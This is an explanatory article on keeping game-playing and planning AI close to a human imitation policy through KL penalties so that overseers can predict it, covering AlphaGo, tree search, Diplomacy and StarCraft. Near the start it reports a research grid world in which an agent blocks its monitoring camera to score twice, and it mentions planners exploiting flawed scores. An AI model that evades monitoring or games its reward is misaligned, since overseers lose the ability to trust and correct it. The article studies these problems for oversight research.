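# Keeping planning AI close to human behaviour so that overseers can predict it

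## Why strong planners are hard to predict

A planning system, or planner, is a program that predicts the results of its available actions and takes the action whose predicted result scores best. Strong planners often choose actions that no person would have chosen or foreseen, which makes them awkward to supervise. To address this, researchers have tried training a second model to imitate people and penalising the planner for departing from that model's behaviour.

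The best-known surprise of this kind comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first thought its move 37 in the second game was a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. A first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an hour or two of guessing at the program's plan after the move. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, according to the Go professional Fan Hui, whom Google Arts & Culture quotes. So the program contained an estimate of how rarely a person would play there, and its search overrode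 it.

Unpredictable moves do no harm in Go, because the rules settle who has won and winning is all that anyone wants from the program. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that move 37 was good *because* the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward might be wrong, a baffling action could mean either that the system has found something good that people missed, or that it has reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer tracks what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can reliably tell which.

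If the commentators had been able to veto AlphaGo's moves, they would probably have blocked move 37. If they had then learned to approve strange moves, they would have had no defence against a strange move that was bad. The overseer of a working system also rarely gets to review every move. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and calls for human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. Choosing those points well requires some idea of what the system will do between them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who is asked only after an irreversible action has received a notification and has no control.

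### Predicting the move and predicting the result

A simple argument links a planner's strength to the difficulty of predicting it. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its exact moves to build something that played better than they did. Strong play is predictable only in a domain so small and closed that people already know the best play.

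They could still predict that it would try to win, and usually that it would succeed. *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you are confident that you will get to the airport.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's. You would therefore make the same forecast for either opponent's next move. But when Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you expect to lose sooner, since it has presumably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

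Overseers who can't predict a strong planner's moves can still try to predict the result, but that forecast is only as good as their knowledge of the planner's goal. A surprising move from a strong planner is evidence that the move scores well by the planner's own measure. If that measure is wrong, the move is evidence that the planner has found an unusually effective way to get something its overseers may not want.

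### The working vocabulary

A **policy** is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Imitation learning produces a policy by training a neural network on records of human games until it gives high probability to the moves the players made. In self-play, a system improves by playing copies of itself and reinforcing the moves that led to wins. AlphaGo learned first from expert games and then from self-play, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play.

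Many game programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that explores likely continuations one at a time and favours those that have turned out well.

The **human policy**, or anchor, is a policy that imitates recorded human actions and to which designers then hold a planner close. Its symbol is τ. To say how close, they need a distance of sorts between two policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a planner's policy π in a given situation it is

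$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Suppose a driver can brake or swerve, and people in that situation brake 90% of the time and swerve 10%. A planner that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. A planner that copies the human proportions has a divergence of zero. One that always swerves has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30, while one that always brakes has a divergence of only 0.11. A planner can therefore be far more consistent than people and still have a low divergence, provided that it sticks to their most common action. Exchanging π and τ changes the result in the first example from 0.51 to 0.37. If we take the 1 in 10,000 figure at face value, a planner certain to play move 37 has a divergence of ln 10,000, about 9.2.

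Two more measures, Elo and move-matching accuracy, come up constantly. Elo rates playing strength, and only the gap between two players' ratings matters. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a 400-point lead means about 91%. Move-matching accuracy is the share of recorded human moves that a model ranks first. It never gets near 100%, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chess imitator Maia ranked the human's move first 51 to 53% of the time, depending on the players' rating, and that a Go imitator did so about 58% of the time. The measure also ignores everything below first place, so a model that gave the human's move a 40% chance and ranked it second gets no more credit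 than one that ruled the move out.

### How engine chess differs from human chess

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) offers a broader comparison than the single example of Move 37. It measures how long AI and human players leave conflicts on the board unresolved. The paper represents each position as a network of pieces and contested empty squares. A link joins two pieces if one can capture the other, or could recapture after an enemy took the other. A link joins a piece to an empty square if the piece could capture an enemy that moved there. "Strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix. It grows as the network gets denser, and it determines how fast the number of paths through the network multiplies with their length.

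The main comparison used 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 tournament games between two of the strongest chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. In both sets, tension climbs through the opening, stays high from roughly the 30th to the 60th half-move, and then falls, faster in the human games. Once they run out of memorised opening theory, grandmasters tend to simplify by trading pieces, while the engines keep more pieces on the board and leave threats unresolved. Captures made up 20.2% of human moves and 13.0% of engine moves.

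Stronger play explains some of this. Among human players rated from 1000 to 2700, total tension per game rose almost linearly with Elo. Stockfish's total also rose with the number of moves it searched ahead, though the relationship was looser. Cerioli and colleagues concede that their measure does not cleanly separate stronger play from distinctively artificial play. When they compared humans with a shallow-searching Stockfish of similar estimated rating, they still found more tension in the engine's games, though they call the rating estimates coarse.

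The human games in the main comparison were fast, whereas the engines typically had two hours each, plus 12 seconds a move. Slower grandmaster games had a similar profile with slightly more tension, so the difference in time limits probably doesn't explain the gap. The study is inconsistent about the peak, which is higher in human games according to the main text but higher in engine games according to an appendix. The slower decline is the more reliable finding. High tension doesn't by itself indicate skill, since players choosing moves at random produced the most.

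The study measured board positions, and nobody in it tried to forecast a move. It is reasonable to infer that engines are harder to predict, because they habitually stay in positions that a person would have resolved. When more threats stay open for longer, an onlooker has more continuations to check.

### Acting human, being predictable, being safe

Human-likeness, overseer predictability and safety are separate properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two. Human-likeness is how closely a system's choices match those people make in the same situations. Overseer predictability is how well the person supervising the system can forecast its next action or the outcome of its behaviour. A system is safe if its actions do not cause serious harm. A planner that plays more like a person is therefore not necessarily easier to oversee, or safer.

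A program that picks its chess moves by sampling from a perfect model of weak club players would be as human-like as possible, but it could still be hard to predict. In a position where such players split evenly among four moves, even the best possible forecaster would be right only one time in four. The program would also blunder as often as the players do. These habits only lose games in chess, but they would be dangerous in a crane operator. Experts can be just as hard to predict. Lee Sedol's move 78 helped him win the fourth game against AlphaGo, and Google gave that move a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same as move 37.

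A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 does not behave like a person, but anyone who knows the rule can predict it perfectly. It is harmless because of what it controls. The same kind of rule controlling a valve in a chemical plant would be just as predictable, but could kill someone if the threshold were wrong.

An agent can be predictable and still cheat. Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world, monitored by a camera, in which an agent earns reward for moving a block to a goal. The designers want it to score only once, but ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) produces an agent that blocks the camera and then scores twice. Someone who has watched it do this a few times can predict what it will do next.

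AlphaGo was safe even though its Move 37 was neither human-like nor predictable, because the worst the move could have done was lose a game of Go.

Forecasting from experience, as with the cheat, also depends on the situation staying the same. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can conclude when the situation changes, assuming the system always takes the action that is best according to its internal model of the world. They call a system strongly predictable in a new situation if past observations rule out every action but one, and weakly predictable if those observations rule out at least one.

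One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows exactly how each treatment has affected past patients, including their blood pressure. The system must then treat new patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit all the old data equally well. Under one, the first treatment succeeds with 20% of the new patients and the second with 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't rule out either treatment, so the system is not even weakly predictable. Weak predictability would often be enough for an overseer, as long as the action it rules out is the dangerous one.

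### The proposal and its price

The proposal is to train a human policy τ on a large set of recorded human actions. The planner then searches as before, except that it now maximises expected reward minus a penalty, the KL divergence from τ multiplied by a weight λ. With a very large λ the planner imitates people, and with λ near zero it is an ordinary optimiser. In between, it favours an action that people rarely take only if the extra expected reward outweighs the penalty. The hope is that an overseer who knows roughly what people do will then know roughly what the system will do, and that the planner will avoid unusual behaviour for which its reward is wrong. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026), which deals with planning human body movements, describes a good policy as limiting the search to plausible human actions. It also raises the possibility that a search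 without that limit was exploiting flaws in the image-similarity score it was meant to maximise.

How much the constraint weakens a planner's play depends on the comparison. The constrained planner may be no weaker than a pure imitator, because imitators are weak. Jacob and colleagues put Maia's strongest version hundreds of Elo points below the players it imitates, and they found that a modest amount of search made it both stronger and better at matching human moves. But the constrained planner does play worse than an unconstrained one. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar loss with their own method, which rewards only plans that an overseer can follow. It rules out harmful strategies that nobody understands, but also excellent ones that nobody understands. The KL penalty for committing to move 37 would be about 9.2 times λ, and if the move was worth less than that, AlphaGo would have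 played something ordinary under the penalty.

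## How a planner is pulled towards human choices

Consider a single situation in which a planner has to act. Let Q(a) be its estimate of the reward it will eventually collect if it takes action a. Instead of taking the action with the highest Q, a penalised planner looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$$

The sum is the expected reward. The penalty is subtracted from it, so the effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward and leaves λ unchanged, the planner behaves as though λ had halved.

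### Solving the objective

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives Q(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. Put that in place of Q(a) in the objective and most of it cancels, leaving

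$$\lambda \ln Z \;-\; \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The choice of π has no effect on λ ln Z. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best the planner can do.

The planner starts from the human probabilities, multiplies each one by e^(Q/λ), and rescales them to sum to 1. Each time the gap in value between two actions grows by λ, the odds in favour of the better one grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A very large λ gives imitation because all the multipliers are then close to 1, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary optimiser because the multiplier of the best action is far larger than the rest. An action with a human probability of exactly zero keeps a probability of zero however good it looks. But neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice a large enough advantage in value can make even the strangest action likely.

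Suppose there are three legal moves. People play A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and the planner values them at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70.

| | A | B | C | Expected value | Divergence from τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Planner, λ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Planner, λ = 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| Pure maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 3.00 |

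At λ = 0.1, playing C every time would score 0.70 − 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.40, less than copying people would. The planner's mixture scores 0.54. It plays C five times as often as people do, but A is still its most likely move.

Halving λ changes the behaviour a lot, because λ is inside an exponential. C is worth 0.20 more than A, which multiplies the odds of C over A by 7.4 at λ = 0.1 and by 55 at λ = 0.05. The two moves become equally likely at a λ of about 0.076. A designer who lowers λ to gain a little strength may therefore switch the planner's most likely move from the one people usually play to one they hardly ever play.

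The example also shows that a compromise between two policies can be harder to predict than either of them. An overseer who always bets on the most common human move would be right 70% of the time about people, 47% at λ = 0.1 and 17% at λ = 0.05. An overseer who knew all the values and did the arithmetic could predict the pure maximiser perfectly, but would still be right only 47% of the time at λ = 0.1.

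The case for the penalty is stronger when the planner's values are wrong. Suppose the planner overrates C, whose true value is 0.40. The pure maximiser then gets 0.40, the penalised planner gets 0.44 at λ = 0.05 and 0.49 at λ = 0.1, and people get 0.51. The penalty limits how much the planner relies on its estimates, whether or not they are right.

### Tree search as a penalised planner

The formula needs values, and in chess or Go the planner has to search for them. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each position s and legal move a, it stores the number of tries N(s,a), the average result Q(s,a), and a prior probability τ(s,a) from a neural network. Each iteration has four steps.

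1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score according to the formula below, in which c is a constant that the designer sets.
2. When it arrives at a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. A second network, the value network, estimates the result of the game from there.
4. The program goes back along the path, adding one to each count and folding the estimate into each average.

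$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

After a set number of iterations, the program picks its real move with probabilities proportional to the counts at the top of the tree.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. It determines how soon the program first tries a move. Suppose c is 2, and an untried move needs a bonus of 0.1 to get the highest score. A move that people play 5% of the time reaches that bonus after one iteration, while a move that they play once in 10,000 times takes 250,000.

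An untried move also has no average result, so the program has to assume one. Jacob and colleagues point out that major programs make different assumptions, and that their designers have sometimes not documented the choice. Some programs treat an untried move as a lost game, which makes them slow to explore, while others use the running average for the position. Jacob and colleagues use the plain average of the moves already tried. The assumption matters for a human-like planner because the untried moves are mostly the ones people seldom play.

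None of this looks like a KL penalty. The designers of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, arrived at the selection formula by hand. But Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the move counts approximate the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

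where N is the number of iterations so far and |A| the number of legal moves. The exact solution gives each move the probability λ_N τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen to make the total equal one. There is no neat expression for α, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection.

Grill and colleagues treat the share of visits that each move has received as a policy. They show that the selection formula always picks the move that would improve the objective fastest if its count went up slightly. They also prove that this move never has more than its share under the exact solution, so the search keeps adding visits to moves that have fallen behind. If the exact solution stayed fixed, no move's share could be off by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 legal moves, that allows an error of 0.36 after 50 iterations and 0.006 after 5,000. In a real search, the exact solution shifts as the value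 estimates improve, so the visit shares have to keep adjusting to it.

Grill and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact version scored far better with 5 iterations per move, but the two versions scored roughly the same from about 24. This is consistent with visit shares being a crude approximation of the exact solution that improves with more search. In several other Atari games, the exact version still had an advantage at 50 iterations. They suggest that positions deep in the tree get few visits even in a long search, so the approximation stays crude there.

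### A penalty that fades as the search grows

As the program searches, the weight λ_N rises until the number of iterations, N, equals the number of legal moves, and then falls, eventually in proportion to 1/√N. With c = 2 and 30 legal moves, it is about 0.18 after 50 iterations, 0.028 after 5,000 and 0.0028 after 500,000. So the longer the program searches past that point, the less it relies on the prior and the more it relies on its own value estimates.

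Reducing the penalty weight as search grows makes sense for a program built only to win, because its estimates get more reliable with search. It is a problem for anyone using the prior to keep the program human-like. If a team moves the program to faster hardware and runs a hundred times as many search iterations per move, the penalty weight falls to about a tenth, even though no settings have changed. To keep the old weight, the team would have to multiply c by ten. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of iterations and then tuning c. A very large c reproduces the human policy, and a c near zero gives a program that picks the move with the best estimate.

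The fading weight probably also explains how AlphaGo could play move 37 despite estimating only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it. Grill and colleagues describe AlphaGo's search as essentially the same as AlphaZero's, and in a long enough search a high estimate of a move's value outweighs a very low prior.

AlphaZero's prior comes from the program's own network, not from a human policy. The designers retrain that network on the results of its searches, so each search stays near the network's latest policy, which keeps changing. The algorithm produces human-like play only if someone replaces the prior with a fixed policy that imitates people.

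The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(π‖τ), the penalty at the start of this section, is large when the planner often does something people hardly ever do, whereas the tree-search version, KL(τ‖π), is large when it hardly ever does something they often do. If people play one move 9,999 times in 10,000 and another move once, and a planner splits evenly between them, KL(π‖τ) is 3.9 and KL(τ‖π) is 0.69. Making the rare move a thousand times rarer among people raises KL(π‖τ) to 7.4 but leaves KL(τ‖π) at 0.69. The penalty implicit in tree search therefore depends mainly on how much the planner neglects common actions, and hardly at all on how unusual its other actions are.

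In the three-move example, with a weight of 0.1, the tree-search version would play C 51% of the time, compared with 25% under KL(π‖τ).

Jacob and colleagues write in a footnote that the exact form of the penalty has not been critical for their purposes, and that any reasonable regularised search works. They were aiming for strength and agreement with the moves people make. Neither depends much on what a planner does with one-in-a-million actions, but an overseer may care about those more than anything else. The form of the penalty hardly matters in a short tree search, because the program won't have visited such a move. In a long search, KL(π‖τ) looks like the safer choice.

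### Games in which everyone moves at once

Tree search assumes that players take turns and that each sees what the last one did, but in Diplomacy all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together on every turn. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk to each other.

If a search tree for rock, paper, scissors has one player move first and the other reply, the first player always loses. All three choices then look equally bad, and the search gives no information about how often to play each. The correct policy is to play each a third of the time. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call tree search unsound for games with simultaneous moves, and add that the best policy in Diplomacy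 may have to be random so that opponents can't predict it. An overseer of a good Diplomacy program can then at best predict how often it will choose each move.

Programs for these games usually look for an equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player would gain by being the only one to change policy. An algorithm called hedge searches for one by simulating the same turn repeatedly and shifting each player towards the actions that would have done well so far. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of each player's policies converges to such an equilibrium. With more players, hedge guarantees only a weaker kind, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

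Jacob and colleagues added a human anchor to hedge and called the result piKL-hedge. Each player i has an anchor τ_i and maximises reward minus λ times KL(π‖τ). At every iteration, each player draws an action from its current policy. For each of a player's possible actions, including those it didn't draw, the algorithm computes the reward that the action would have earned against what the others drew. Let Q^(t−1)(a) be the average of those rewards before iteration t. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the policy for iteration t is

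$$\pi_i^{t}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

The temperature κ shrinks roughly as 1/√t. It keeps the early policies spread out when the averages still rest on a few random draws. With λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.1 in the three-move example, the policy would be 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, which is flatter than the final answer. As κ goes to zero, the expression becomes τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as for a planner acting alone. If λ is zero instead, the expression reduces to ordinary hedge.

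The final policy is the plain average of the policies from all the iterations. The latest policy may be a poor guide because the players can keep reacting to each other without settling. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, one player leans towards rock, the other shifts to paper, the first moves to scissors, and so on. The averages can settle even when this happens. Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average policy can be from τ, and this limit gets tighter as λ rises.

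Colonel Blotto illustrates the trade-off. In this small game, two players secretly divide ten coins among three fields, and the larger stake wins each field. As λ rose, the policy moved towards the anchor and became easier for an ideal opponent to exploit. The anchor gave every action equal probability, so this test only checks the mechanism.

A unit in Diplomacy has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 10^14 combinations, far too many to search exhaustively. Jacob and colleagues' program looks only one turn ahead. It takes up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation network, runs 512 iterations of piKL-hedge over them, and uses a value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

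Human games therefore shape the program's choice through the shortlist, the value network, which also learned from human games, and the penalty. Without the penalty, the shortlist isn't enough to keep choices close to human ones. An earlier program, SearchBot, also took its candidates from an imitation network, but chose among them without any pull towards the human probabilities. Jacob and colleagues found that this kind of search predicts human players much worse than imitation does. Even when limited to 30 plausible actions, a search can easily favour ones that people rarely choose.

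The other six players in the simulation also have human anchors, so the program plans against opponents who play roughly as people do but blunder less. Bakhtin and colleagues later drew λ at random in each iteration to represent players who depart from the anchor by different amounts.

### Applying the penalty during training

In all of these methods, the planner uses the human policy when it chooses actions. Designers can also apply the penalty earlier, while reinforcement learning trains the network that will choose the actions.

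The best-known case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and command an army in real time. The network first learned to imitate anonymised human games (DeepMind, 2019). This imitator beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a gold-ranked person, in 95% of games. The network then trained through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. The penalty still let the program become far stronger than the imitator. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the finished program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

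AlphaStar's designers kept it close to human play to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as Jacob and colleagues quote them, not to make it predictable. A program that starts with random actions in StarCraft would almost never find a sensible plan, and one that trains only to win may settle on a few plans and forget the rest. Staying near human play helps with both problems. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same observation about most earlier uses of the penalty in reinforcement learning. AlphaStar is therefore evidence that a program can play very strongly with the penalty, but not that people could foresee what it would do.

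*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) still uses this technique. It trains simulated drivers for 20 billion steps of self-play and adds λ times the average of KL(τ‖π), the same direction as in tree search, to the usual training loss. The average is over the situations that the simulated drivers get into, not over the recorded human drives. Self-play soon leads to situations that are missing from the recordings, and a penalty confined to the recordings would leave behaviour there unconstrained. The anchor must therefore predict what a person would do in situations where it may have no examples of human driving.

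*Faynt* (2026), which trains players for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, penalises departures from the imitation policy in a similar way. The smaller of its two networks went through a second round of self-play, with a lower weight on that penalty and an additional penalty in the opposite direction. This round started from the network produced by the first, but departures were still measured from the original imitation policy.

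Memory complicates the penalty, because a human player's next action depends on what that player has noticed so far, and the imitation network keeps its own running record of this. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), on StarCraft II, describes two ways to compute the penalty. One runs the imitation network alongside the learner throughout each game, so that it builds up its own memory. The other gives the imitation network the learner's memory afterwards. Training may have changed that memory so much that the imitation network can no longer use it properly, and the penalty would then pull the learner towards something other than human play.

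A planner that applies the penalty while deciding computes the human probabilities for each situation it faces. An overseer can compare these with the planner's own probabilities and raise λ before the next move. If designers apply the penalty only in training, the finished network chooses its moves without comparing them with the human policy. It learned to stay close to human choices in the situations it was trained on, but it may not do so in others, and changing λ requires retraining.

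With the training approach, the finished network can act immediately, which matters in a real-time game or a moving car. Bakhtin and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use penalised search to generate the self-play games that train their networks, and again when the finished program plays, with the same fixed human anchor throughout.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

Starting self-play from a human policy does not replace the penalty, because the training objective has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

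In a simplified model of training, starting from a human policy is equivalent to applying a penalty whose weight falls towards zero as training goes on. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every action a by e^(ηQ(a)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After k steps from the human policy τ, the probabilities are proportional to τ(a)·exp(kηQ(a)), which is the penalised planner's solution with λ = 1/(kη). With η = 0.1 and the values from the three-move example, the program matches the λ = 0.1 planner after 100 steps and the λ = 0.05 planner after 200. After 1,000 steps it plays C more than 99.999% of the time, so the human policy has almost no effect on its choices.

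Real training is more complicated, partly because the values also change in self-play. Many human habits are useful only because other people share them. When a program plays copies of itself, the copies all drift together, and a convention they no longer recognise stops being rewarded, which causes further drift. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Starting them off in English would help at first, but without a penalty nothing would stop their usage from changing, as long as all the copies changed together.

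Diplomacy programs have shown this drift. Jacob and colleagues report that cooperation between the players broke down when an earlier team trained an imitation policy further with reinforcement learning. They also measured how often two self-play programs matched human orders. DORA, which starts from random networks, matched them 29.1% of the time. The other program starts from human-trained networks, and its designers keep the updated policy out of the self-play games to limit drift. It matched them 37.8% of the time, still well below imitation.

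Bakhtin and colleagues tracked several programs during training and evaluated them all with the same search settings. A program that started from human networks but had no penalty grew steadily worse at predicting human moves, as did DORA. A penalised program stayed accurate while its scores improved. Starting from human networks still led to better results against human-like opponents than a random start.

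The StarCraft project from 2021 offers a weaker hint of the same effect. Of its three training runs, the one without a KL penalty produced the most unusual strategy. The write-up attributes this "presumably" to the missing penalty, but the runs also differed in other ways, including their opponents.

A penalty can also fail to keep a planner close to human choices if the reference point it uses changes during training. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft II project, had a weaker imitator of human play than AlphaStar's, which had reached Diamond rank. The *TStarBot-X* imitator struggled against players at Platinum, one rank lower. A fixed penalty for departing from such a weak player kept the main program from improving efficiently. The team therefore added a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the program itself, and updated that version after each period of training.

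Moving the anchor steadies the learning, because no single period can change the program too much, but the small changes add up. In the simplified model, k periods with a moving anchor and weight λ end in the same place as one period with a fixed human anchor and weight λ/k, so after ten periods the effective weight is a tenth of λ. If the imitator is poor, the choice is therefore between a fixed anchor, which keeps the program close to mediocre human play, and a moving one, which lets it gradually drift away from human play.

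## What can be proved about staying close to a human policy

Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about piKL-hedge, the algorithm for games in which everyone moves at once. The first limits how far the algorithm's policy can be from the human policy, and the second limits how much a player in a two-player game could gain by abandoning the algorithm's policy.

### A limit on distance and a limit on error

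The distance theorem is about the average policy π̄ that a player has after T iterations:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \parallel \tau) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(D + \frac{R_T}{T}\right)$$

D is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards the player can receive. R_T is the player's regret, the extra penalised reward it would have earned over the T iterations by always using the single policy that was best in hindsight. If the policies change slowly enough from one iteration to the next, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Regret per iteration then shrinks towards zero and the limit approaches D/λ, which halves when λ doubles.

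The proof compares piKL-hedge with a player that copies the human policy at every iteration and so has no penalty. Apart from regret, piKL-hedge gets at least as much reward after the penalty as the copier does. Its reward before the penalty can exceed the copier's by at most D, so its penalty is also at most D, again apart from regret. Dividing by λ gives the result.

The theorem holds for any number of players, regardless of their interests or what the other players do. It requires that rewards have a known range and that the human policy give every action some probability. The rewards don't have to be accurate, so the limit holds even if a value network badly misjudges positions, as long as its estimates stay within the range. But the theorem applies to only one decision at a time.

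The equilibrium theorem needs a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with both players running the algorithm. Their average policies then approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy. If the two players have different values of λβ, the larger one applies. β depends on the action that people take least often:

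$$\beta = \max_a \ln\frac{1}{\tau(a)}$$

This works because the policies approach an exact equilibrium of the penalised game. At that equilibrium, a player can raise its raw reward only by incurring a bigger penalty, and no penalty is bigger than λβ. In the Colonel Blotto game there are 66 ways to divide ten coins among three fields, so if the anchor gives each the same probability, β is ln 66, about 4.2. At λ = 0.01, neither player could gain more than 0.042 by changing its policy. If the rarest human action has a probability of one in a million, β is 13.8.

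The two theorems are hard to use together, and if the players have the same λ, D and β, there is no λ at which both are informative. No policy can be further than β from the human policy, because the furthest a planner can go is to play the rarest human action every time. The distance theorem is therefore informative only when D/λ is less than β, which means λ must be above D/β. No player can gain more than D by switching, so the equilibrium theorem is informative only when λ is below D/β.

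The three-move example illustrates the problem. D is 0.20 and β is 3.00, so the dividing line is at λ = 0.067. At λ = 0.1, the distance limit is 2.0, but the error limit is 0.30, which is more than the whole range of rewards. At λ = 0.05, the error limit of 0.15 is useful, but the distance limit of 4.0 is above the maximum possible. The planner does much better than either guarantee. At λ = 0.1, its actual divergence is 0.24 and it gives up 0.14 of reward.

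The guarantees are even weaker at the settings researchers use in Diplomacy. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so D is 1. At λ = 0.1 the distance limit is 10, which excludes nothing unless the human policy gives some action a probability below 1 in 22,000. After the opening turn, Bakhtin and colleagues' finished program uses λ = 0.0001, which raises the limit to 10,000. The equilibrium theorem doesn't apply to a seven-player game like Diplomacy. Researchers therefore have to measure how close these programs stay to human play.

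Bakhtin and colleagues later strengthened the theory in two ways. Their regret bound holds for any step size. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games the latest policies, not only the averages, converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. Uniqueness matters to an overseer because a game without the penalty can have many equilibria, and an algorithm might reach different ones on different runs. With the penalty, the rewards, anchors and penalty weights determine a single equilibrium.

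If the anchor gives every action the same probability, that destination is a quantal response equilibrium, a model of imperfect players that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1995. Each player's probability of choosing an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, given that everyone else chooses the same way. Jacob and colleagues describe piKL as a generalisation that adds what people are likely to do in the first place. In the three-move example with λ = 0.1, the planner would play C 74% of the time with an even anchor, but it plays C only 25% of the time with the human anchor because people mostly overlook that move.

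### Forecasting the planner with the human policy

Suppose an overseer knows only the human policy and uses it to forecast the planner's next action. A standard score for such forecasts is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the overseer gave to the action the planner took. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 3.00 if it was 5%. It is measured in nats, like the KL divergences above.

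The planner takes action a with probability π(a), so the overseer's average loss is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\tau(a) \;=\; -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a) \;+\; \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} \;=\; H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\tau)$$

H(π), the entropy of the planner's policy, measures how random its choices are. It is zero for a planner that always does the same thing in a given situation. The average loss is the planner's randomness plus its policy's distance from the human policy, and the penalty applies only to the distance.

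| Who is acting | Randomness H(π) | Distance from τ | Overseer's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
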